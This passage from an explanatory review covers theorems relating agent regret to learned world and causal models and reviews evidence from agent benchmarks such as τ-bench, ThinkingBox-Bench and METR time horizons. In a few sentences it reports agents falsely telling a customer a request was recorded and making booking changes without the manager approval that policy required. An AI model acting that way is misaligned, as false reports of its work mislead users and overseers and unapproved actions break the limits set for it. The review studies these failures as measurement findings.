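4. The tester keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, and certifies the transition if the reference value lies between them. The estimate of P is (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), for the first r at which the agent picked the smaller number.

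For ten pushes of the sticking door and δ = 0.1, a perfect agent prefers seven openings to six, and also prefers seven to eight. Its choices put P between 0.61 and 0.75, with an estimate of 0.68. The reference value of 0.7 lies in that range, so the transition passes. An agent that believes the door opens half the time prefers five openings to six, which sets an upper limit of 0.57, and the transition fails. (Transitions that always or never happen need a separate test, in which one wrong answer is enough to fail.)

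The reference value is essential because the second agent's choices look exactly like those of a perfect agent at a door that opens half the time. Only someone who knows how often the door opens can tell the two cases apart. Lu and colleagues suggest taking the value from a simulator, logs of past interactions or targeted measurements. The owner of a web shop, for example, could look up how often a submitted checkout form goes through. Certification is therefore a way to audit an agent rather than to learn about the environment, since the tester already knows the probability and checks the agent's choices against it. Lu and colleagues hope to remove the need for a reference value in future work.

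Like the procedure in Theorem 1, Lu and colleagues' test uses only the agent's first action for each goal. It therefore measures something narrower than the aim in their lay summary for ICML 2026, which is to identify what an agent "truly understands well enough to rely on". With a language-model agent, a tester would have to check separately whether it can complete the n tries that follow that action.

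### Comparing the two bounds

Theorem 3.2 of Lu and colleagues states that the estimate for a certified transition satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 1. The second term does not depend on n, so more tries can't reduce it. In Theorem 3.2, n is the number of tries, whereas in Theorem 1 it is the depth of the goal. A goal with 100 tries has depth 201. The table shows the largest error that each formula allows at P = 0.5, with Theorem 1 calculated for both meanings of n.

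| Regret δ | Theorem 3.2, n = 100 (100 tries) | Theorem 1, n = 100 (depth 100) | Theorem 1, 100 tries (depth 201) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.056 |
| 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.092 | 0.065 |

The newer formula gives a much tighter error bound than the older one for an agent that loses 1% of the achievable success, but a looser bound for one that loses 20%. With 100 tries for both, the two formulas give the same bound at a δ of about 0.14. At δ = 0.4 the newer formula is useless, because always guessing 0.5 would guarantee a smaller error.

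The newer bound also loses its advantage at greater depth. At δ = 0.1 it cannot fall below 0.031, and Theorem 1 gives a tighter bound from about 240 tries. Lu and colleagues write that their bound is tighter at all depths, but their results table shows that the older bound is tighter at δ = 0.15 from 300 tries onwards.

The second term comes from the choice of test goals. When P is 0.5, exactly 61 successes in 100 tries are about two-thirds as likely as exactly 60, so an agent with δ = 0.4 can choose 61, even though both numbers are far from the expected 50. It can't choose the less likely option with the goals in Theorem 1, because "at most 60" has a probability of 98% and "more than 60" only 2%.

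We can also calculate directly, without either formula, how far an agent's choices could mislead the tester. With 100 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the possible error is about 0.13 for the "exactly" goals and 0.02 for the "at most" goals. At δ = 0.1, it is 0.03 for the "exactly" goals and less than 0.01 for the "at most" goals. The formula in Theorem 3.2 therefore overstates the possible error at high δ, but the older "at most" goals are more informative in both cases. The newer theorem looks better at low δ mainly because Theorem 1 relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose.

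The error bound that Cifuentes proves for agents that randomise goes to zero as depth increases for any fixed δ below one half, so an agent does not have to be nearly perfect for the error to keep shrinking. With 100 tries at P = 0.5, the bound is 0.079 at δ = 0.1 and 0.117 at δ = 0.4. Theorem 1 and its extension are therefore the results to use for an agent that loses a fifth or more of the achievable success. Theorem 3.2 is useful when a tester already has reason to think that the agent is very reliable at a particular step.

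### Reading a model from an agent that fails

Theorem 3.3 covers the case where an observer overestimates an agent's competence. The agent's regret exceeds γ on every goal in some set, but the observer believes it is at most some smaller number δ. The observer then looks for a model of the world in which the agent's behaviour would be as good as expected. For example, if Robot A avoids a door because of its handle, an observer might conclude that the door is usually jammed.

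According to Lu and colleagues, such a model can fit the agent's behaviour on all these goals and still be wrong about some transition by more than (γ − δ)V/((2 − δ)n), where V is the best achievable success probability and n is the number of steps. For a goal that a perfect agent always achieves, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.04 for ten steps and 0.004 for a hundred. These are minimum errors, so the mistake about the jammed door could be much larger. The proof assumes that a model exists in which the agent looks competent, and derives how wrong that model must be.

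This is consistent with the accurate models in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, because their figures are averages over many transitions, while Theorem 3.3 guarantees an error in at least one. The average error can be 0.03 even if a few estimates are badly wrong, and the observer cannot tell from the agent's choices which ones they are.

### How much of a world passes the test

Lu and colleagues tried their procedure in a world that also had 20 states and 5 actions. Some of its transitions represented picking up a key and opening a door. They trained ten agents on random walks of 4,000 steps. Like Richens and colleagues' agents, these planned using a learned table of probabilities, so this experiment is no better evidence that competence produces a model. The researchers then tested 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The table shows the share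 that passed.

| Tolerated regret δ | 25 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

Most transitions failed at nearly every setting. Four thousand steps give an average of only 40 observations for each action in each state, so the agents' own estimates were often off by several percentage points. More tries narrow the range the reference value has to fall into, so fewer transitions pass. At the higher values of δ, the pass rate soon levels off because the range stops narrowing.

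The estimates that passed at δ = 0.01 and 100 tries had an average error of about 0.003. A small error was to be expected, because the procedure had already discarded every transition on which the agent's choices disagreed with the true probability. The pass rates are more informative about the agents, since they show how little of a small world an agent may know precisely.

Another test, in a 100-state environment based on Atari games, fits the theory less well. At δ = 0.01, the reported mean error rose from 0.028 at 10 tries to 0.053 at 100 tries, although Theorem 3.2 limits the error of a certified transition to 0.008 at 100 tries. The figures would be consistent with the theorem if the average included transitions that had failed the test, but the paper does not say that it did.

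The last experiment used a maze of 25 by 25 cells, in which the agent could move in four directions or stay still. It learned from 30,000 random steps, about ten for each action in each cell, and planned its routes with A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Lu and colleagues ran the certification with δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, then chose where to put the objects for two tasks. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed.

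The agent consistently fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it walked into walls and often got stuck in loops. Lu and colleagues chose the positions to produce this contrast, and they illustrate it with typical routes instead of success rates. The example still shows how much a score can depend on the choice of tasks. This agent would score very well on a benchmark of key-and-door tasks and very badly on one of pen-and-paper tasks, although its knowledge of the maze is the same in both.

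In the maze, the failures must come from errors in the learned map, since A* finds the shortest path on whatever map it receives. For agents in general, bad planning could also explain a failure, so Lu and colleagues make no claim about what an agent knows at transitions that fail the test.

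## Theorems on changed environments and on optimal policies

The theorems in the last two sections keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. An older paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. It proves that an agent that still does well after every change must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model includes which events cause others, as well as which occur together, so it can be used to predict what happens when somebody intervenes.

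### One decision in an altered environment

The environment in this theorem is a set of variables linked by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a single decision and receives a utility score from 0 to 1. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not change any other variable that the score depends on, and that no single policy is best for every set of probabilities.

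Suppose a dispatcher must send the day's parcels by bicycle or van. The bicycle scores 1 on a dry road and 0 on a flooded one, and the van scores 0.6 on either. The road floods with probability 0.8 when it rains and 0.1 when it doesn't.

The alterations are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value. For example, an intervention could fix the weather at "rain", add five degrees to the temperature, or swap "flooded" and "dry". A mixture of two interventions applies one with probability q and the other the rest of the time. The agent always knows which intervention is in force, and it must do well under every such mixture, for every variable in the environment, even when some of its inputs are hidden.

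Regret in this theorem is a difference and not a share: δ is the best achievable expected score minus the agent's expected score.

To measure how likely rain is to flood the road, a tester makes it rain with probability q and otherwise drains the road, which prevents a flood. The dispatcher knows q but not what happened that day. A perfect dispatcher uses the bicycle while the chance of a flood is below 0.4. Rain causes a flood with probability 0.8, so the dispatcher switches to the van at q = 0.5, where the chance of a flood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The tester knows the scores but not the 0.8, and recovers it by dividing 0.4 by 0.5. A similar mixture with dry weather gives the probability of a flood without rain, 0.1. Records of past days could show only that rain and floods occur together, but this test shows that rain causes floods, because forcing the weather changes the chance of a flood.

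An agent with δ = 0.04 can switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, which puts the estimate between 0.73 and 0.89. Halving δ roughly halves the error, giving an estimate between 0.76 and 0.84. At δ = 0.2, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1. In general, by Theorem 2 of Richens and Everitt, the error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The procedure may also miss causes whose effect is about as small as δ, but it does not report false ones. The theorem has no counterpart to goal depth, so a tester can't compensate for a large δ by setting longer goals.

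Richens and Everitt tried the procedure in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They built this agent from the known optimal policies, so the experiment tests the procedure, not whether competent agents acquire causal models.

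### Why this requires more knowledge than new goals

Richens and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose each state records both the weather and the condition of the road. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of every combination on the next day, and an agent can use it to plan perfectly for any goal. But the same table is almost always compatible with rain causing floods and with floods causing rain. The difference matters only once somebody drains the road, because the agent then has to know whether that will also stop the rain. (The table does contain some causal knowledge, since it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much an agent needs.)

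The 2024 theorem therefore has a stronger conclusion and a premise that is harder to meet. It covers only decisions that do not change the environment, which would exclude most language-model agents, because they edit files and place orders. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction and applies the result to sequences of decisions in partly hidden environments. However, its algorithm for recovering the causal model relies on optimal policies, a much stricter condition than low regret.

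A blog post, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem learns of them directly. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must also have a causal model. The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the theorem's premise easier to satisfy.

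*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* covers agents that are not told which environment they are in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must reach that point with a different memory in each. For a language-model agent, the transcript can supply that difference, for example through an error message from a renamed tool. Telling two environments apart takes less knowledge than predicting what happens in either of them. The paper's second theorem recovers transition probabilities only under the assumption that the agent's memory is enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of additional test goals.

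### What an optimal policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, return to a fixed environment and consider a single objective. They find the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and replace them with a reward for being in certain states, added up or averaged over time. They ask how much an observer who initially knows nothing about the environment learns about it by learning which policy is optimal.

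In an environment with n states and m actions, knowing the optimal policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that is not the same in every state. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and in almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

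In a world of 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of that world has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy supplies roughly one yes-or-no answer for every 41 of them. An optimal choice between the sticking door and the lift shows which option is better, but not that the door opens seven times in ten. This result uses only one goal, whereas the 2025 theorem uses many to recover a whole model.

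The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, has no memory and never randomises. It also assumes that all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely at the start, though the result extends to other starting beliefs that treat the actions alike. This assumption fits software poorly because two buttons in a program often do exactly the same thing. Several policies are then optimal, and the count no longer applies.

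Tests also cannot establish exact optimality. In almost every environment, one wrong action in one state makes a policy suboptimal, and small chances of error compound over many states as they do over many sub-goals. Even a perfect record proves little, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts in a row.

Harwood and his co-authors leave the case of nearly optimal policies to future work. A policy known to be wrong in at most 2 of the 20 states would still provide at least 34 of the 46 bits of information. But benchmarks measure lost reward, not the number of wrong choices, and an agent can choose wrongly in many states that it rarely visits without losing much reward.

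### Renamed actions and reordered tools

Researchers can at least partly measure whether regret stays low across alterations by rerunning the same tasks after changing something. The mildest change is to rename the actions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, did this in 16 environments, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in another. The action descriptions remained accurate, and the environments worked as before.

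AgentLM-14b, an older model that its developers had fine-tuned on transcripts from the same benchmark, scored 61.2 in a simulated web shop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. Some fine-tuned agents kept trying to use the old names. General models mostly coped with the renaming, but there were exceptions. GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 in the shop with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with symbols. Renaming doesn't change the best achievable score, so the whole drop counts as additional regret. AgentLM-14b's additional regret is more than 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

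*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) describes a small model that, after one form of training, had to choose between equivalent tools with different costs. Its accuracy was 70.8% when the correct tool was listed first and 16.5% when the costlier tool was. The model had apparently learned to choose by position rather than cost, and a test using only the first order would have made it look fairly competent at comparing costs.

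Some of these failures are easy to repair. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with outdated examples, renamed fields and irrelevant extra tools. A repair procedure raised one model's accuracy from 63.5% to 84.5%. The theorems treat a model and its surrounding software as one policy, so the repaired agent has lower regret.

### Wrong instructions and failing tools

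Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AgentPerturb*. They took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across several software applications. They made 12 altered versions of each task by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors. The changes affected the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Another language model checked that each altered task was still solvable, though in some cases the agent would have to ask the user for the missing information.

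All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon counts only complete successes.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
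| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Each model had one run per version, and a single Toolathlon task is worth 4 points in the original condition, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain why all ten models scored lower on both benchmarks, however. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the original APEX-Agents tasks and lost almost half of it on the changed ones.

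Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned a possible problem, and in 13 the first error was to treat a corrupted value as correct and continue. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the score by about 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only about 5. A tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the problem is harder to notice than a missing tool.

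*AgentPerturb* leaves the environment unchanged and gives the agent a false or incomplete account of it, whereas the 2024 theorem assumes that the environment changes and the agent receives a true account of the change. An agent could have an excellent causal model of an office and still follow a procedure that somebody has secretly corrupted. Renaming actions doesn't fit the theorem either, because Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the agent's own decision.

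Tests with failing tools come closer, because the failures change what happens when the agent acts. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reviews several, including ToolMaze, which measures how well agents recover. Adding a message that named the problem and the tools available for recovery raised the average success of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding out what had changed, which the theorem assumes the agent already knows, but the agents still failed most of the time with the message.

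### From a drop in score to a regret bound

Researchers usually report robustness relative to an agent's own baseline. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, for example, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide accuracy in the altered environment by accuracy in the original one and cap the result at 1. This ratio is a sensible measure of stability, but it can't replace regret, because an agent can do equally badly in both environments. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5% of its score on APEX-Agents, the smallest loss of the ten models, yet its score of 39.0 on the altered tasks was less than half of GPT-5.6-Sol's.

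Regret is measured against the best possible agent. If such an agent could score 100 on every altered task, GPT-5.6-Sol's average regret was about 0.19 on APEX-Agents and 0.70 on Toolathlon. Worst-case regret can't be lower than average regret, so no bound below these figures could hold across the altered tasks. In the dispatcher example, a δ of 0.2 already left the estimate anywhere between 0.53 and 1. GPT-5.6-Sol is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and a later one may do better, but it would have to do so on every alteration, not just on average.

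None of these studies changes the causes at work in an environment one at a time, tells the agent truthfully what has changed, and compares its choices with a calculated optimum. A tester could do all this in a simulated web shop by changing how often payments fail, or making delivery times depend on stock levels, and running each version many times. The *Illustrated Summary* suggests an even simpler approach, which is to describe each change to a language model in text and ask for a decision. The decisions would reveal which causal relationships the model represents, and the tester could check those against the simulator.

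## Customer-service tasks run many times

To calculate an agent's regret on a task, a tester needs to know how often the agent completes it and how often the best possible agent would. Customer service is one of the few kinds of work where testers can estimate both. They can reset a simulated company's database and repeat the same request as often as they like. The company's written rules usually allow only one correct outcome, which the best possible agent should nearly always reach.

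### How τ-bench scores an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set at a fictional online shop and 50 at a fictional airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent succeeds if it records the return, changes nothing else and tells the customer how much each option would save.

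The final database is a better guide to success than the transcript, which can look fine when the work isn't done. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room when the booking's request field was still empty. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and compared the database check with the verdict of a language model acting as judge. The two agreed only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations the agent made a change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A success rate from such a judge would be useless for calculating regret. The database check also misses some failures. An agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by processing a return without first asking the customer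 to confirm it.

### From success rate to regret

Suppose an agent completes one particular task with probability s, and the best possible agent completes it with probability s*. Then

regret = 1 − s/s*.

If the agent succeeds in 60% of runs and a perfect agent always would, the regret is 0.4. If a perfect agent would succeed 90% of the time, the regret is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or about 0.33. Since the perfect agent's success rate, s*, can't be more than 1, regret can't be more than the raw failure rate, 1 − s. A tester can therefore use the failure rate as an upper limit on regret without knowing s*.

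In these benchmarks, s* can fall below 1 because the simulated customer makes mistakes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, checked for such mistakes in ThinkingBox-Bench, a newer benchmark of the same kind. Two language models reviewed 19,390 of the customer's messages and flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory, but human reviewers who checked a sample of the flags confirmed only about half. If such mistakes made a perfect agent fail one run in twenty, an agent with a 60% success rate would have a regret of 0.37 instead of 0.40.

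An agent's average regret over a set of tasks is at least the gap between its success rate and that of any better agent, because the best possible agent does at least as well as the better one. On ThinkingBox-Bench's auto-insurance tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 8.3% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 65.8%, so Opus 4.6's average regret on these tasks is between about 0.57 and 0.92.

Faulty tasks are a bigger problem than confused customers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. If no agent can pass a task, s* is 0 and the formula is undefined. Such a task can't violate a regret bound, because the bound requires only a share of the best achievable success rate, which is 0. An agent that passed the 26 sound tasks and failed the other 24 would score 52%, but its regret could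 still be 0 on every task that can be passed.

The choice of tasks therefore makes a large difference to the scores. GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 tests, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. In 2026, Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent with 83.1% on the 26 sound airline tasks, which puts its average regret at 0.17 or less. On all 50 tasks, Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* has scores such as 52.8% and 58.8%. (The second of these is above 52%, so agents can pass at least some of the faulty tasks.)

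Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark scores, ranked Step-3.5-Flash first on τ-bench in April 2026 with 88.2%, though the scores it collects come from different set-ups. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) reports success rates from 64.3% to 83.6% for sixteen systems on a related benchmark of 555 customer-relations tasks. The best agents therefore often have an average regret below 0.2 on this kind of work.

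### Two ways to score 60%

An agent with low average regret can still fail some goals completely, as the simulated agents did, so a low average does not establish a regret bound. Suppose that two customer-service agents both score 60% on tasks that a perfect agent would always complete. One agent completes each task with probability 0.6, so like Robot B it satisfies a bound of 0.4. The other always completes 60% of the tasks and never completes the rest. Its regret on the tasks it fails is 1, so like Robot A it satisfies no useful bound.

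Yao and colleagues introduced a measure that separates the two. *Pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of a task, averaged over tasks. For the steady agent, pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. For the uneven agent it is 60%. To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, testers calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

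pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 15 of 20 runs succeed, for example, 5.1% of the possible groups of eight contain no failure.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. Given its average success rate of 61.2%, its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had been equally likely to pass every task, and about 61% if it had always passed some tasks and always failed the others. Its success rate must therefore have varied a lot between tasks.

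A high pass^k helps a company, which can give the agent the tasks it always completes and leave the rest to people. But by the theorems' standard, the uneven agent is the worse of the two, despite its much higher pass^8. Pass^k is also still an average, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out, so it can't show how an agent does on any particular task. In a benchmark of 507 tasks, a single task that the agent always fails lowers the average success rate and pass^k by at most 0.2 percentage points, but if that task is solvable, it raises the worst-case regret to 1.

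### Tasks that agents always or never pass

A regret bound has to be checked against each task's results. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, which cover a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. They counted how many tasks each model passed every time and how many it never passed.

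| Model | Average success | Never passed | Passed 1 to 19 times | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the uneven agent and Kimi-K3 to the steady one. (The paper also gives a pass^20 for each model, but for most models it comes from a formula that runs high. Kimi-K3's is 17.6%, although it passed only 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4%, every time.)

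Faulty tasks can't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's failures. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it passed at least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed. The set-up may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's failures, because Li and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort and counted technical errors as failures. Newer models may fail fewer tasks.

For software in which every action has a fixed result, the 2025 theorem requires only a regret below 1, but it requires this on every test goal. A single success on a task proves that the agent's regret on that task is below 1. Of the 18 models, Kimi-K3 comes closest to meeting this standard, although several others have higher averages. It still failed 31 tasks on every attempt. Some of those tasks may be faulty. Li and colleagues checked every task by hand, which makes faults less likely, but Yao and colleagues had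 also refined their tasks by hand, and the auditors still found errors. Even a perfect record would be only indirect evidence, because customer-service tasks are not the either-or goals of the theorem.

Agents fail some of these tasks by ignoring a rule. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to swap a hotel suite for a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs, so its regret on this task is probably around 0.75 or higher. After brief further training on other tasks, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 runs. The number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107, while its average pass rate rose only from 51.7% to 60.8%. The training clearly made the model more dependable, but worst-case regret depends on the tasks it fails most often, and the number of tasks it always passes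 doesn't measure how it does on those.

### Consistent agents can have high regret

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest study of reliability across repeated runs. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the 26 sound airline tasks and each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and handling files. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next word. Results still differed between runs, partly because of rounding differences on the servers. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore not satisfy the theorem's condition of deterministic choice.

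Rabanser and colleagues measure *outcome consistency* by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is an agent's success rate on a task. The result is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run and 0 if the agent succeeds on each task half the time. Even the newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had only modest consistency. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, possibly because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. The researchers also combined consistency with robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. Over two years of releases, this score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

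Consistency has little to do with whether language-model agents satisfy a regret bound. Given enough runs, the steady agent with a 60% success rate would have a consistency of 0.04, while the uneven agent would have a perfect 1, as would an agent that failed every task. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent of accuracy, because in engineering a predictable failure is often better than a random one. For meeting a regret bound, a random failure is better.

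### How many runs and tasks are enough

A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate on a single task. If the agent succeeds with probability s, it fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. After n straight failures, the highest s still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. The same reasoning gives the lowest plausible s after n straight successes.

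| Runs of one task | If all fail, s could be as high as | If all succeed, s could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 6 | 39% | 61% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 29 | 10% | 90% |

Six failures in six runs are therefore compatible with a success probability of 39%, and six is the number of runs that the evaluation organisation METR typically uses. To show that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, and so has a regret of at most 0.1, a tester needs 29 runs without a failure. To show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, the tester needs 299 runs without a failure.

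Many benchmarks run each task far fewer times. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on software products, Kimi-K3 passed 87.6% of tasks at least once in three runs and 58.8% in all three. It failed the other 12.4% in all three runs, but that is too few to tell whether an agent never completes a task or was unlucky. Kimi-K3 might still complete some of those tasks more than half the time.

The 95% confidence in these calculations also applies to one task at a time. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing it 20 times in a row, so some of Claude Opus 5's 241 perfect records may be partly luck. Selecting tasks for their perfect records favours those on which the agent was lucky, so a tester would need to run these tasks again to claim a regret bound for them alone. To be 95% confident that an agent completes *every one* of 507 tasks at least 90% of the time,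 a tester would need about 88 runs of each without a failure, or nearly 45,000 runs in total.

Even that would cover only the tasks in the benchmark. If a tester draws 507 tasks at random from a much larger set and finds none that the agent always fails, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.6% of the set consists of tasks the agent always fails. Richens and colleagues used 100,000 test goals in a small random world of 20 states, where a limit of 0.6% would still allow almost 600 such failures. A larger sample would lower the limit but couldn't show that there are none. Existing benchmarks don't support even this weaker conclusion about the work that agents do in practice, because their tasks aren't random samples of it. Li and colleagues wrote their tasks from a confidential collection of support cases and don't claim that they are a random sample.

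## METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that succeeds at long goals, and customer-service scores give little information about length. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures length directly, using the time a skilled person needs for each task. It then estimates the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to one half. By November 2026, that length had reached about a working week for the best models. However, the theorem measures length in ordered sub-goals (n) rather than hours of human work, and it requires a limit on the worst regret (δ), which an average over tasks does not provide.

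### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR defined the *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also sets out the procedure:

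1. People attempt each task as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. The agent attempts each task in six separate runs, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail.
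3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

METR used a suite of 228 tasks for most of its published figures. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from about a second to just under 30 hours. The curve is

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

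where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. It reaches 80% at a length of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, Alexander Barry of METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The same analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The gap is wide because the model's curve is shallow (β is about 0.6), so its success rate changes slowly with task length.

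### From four minutes to twelve hours

The first five horizons in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last comes from Barry, and its confidence interval comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
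| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

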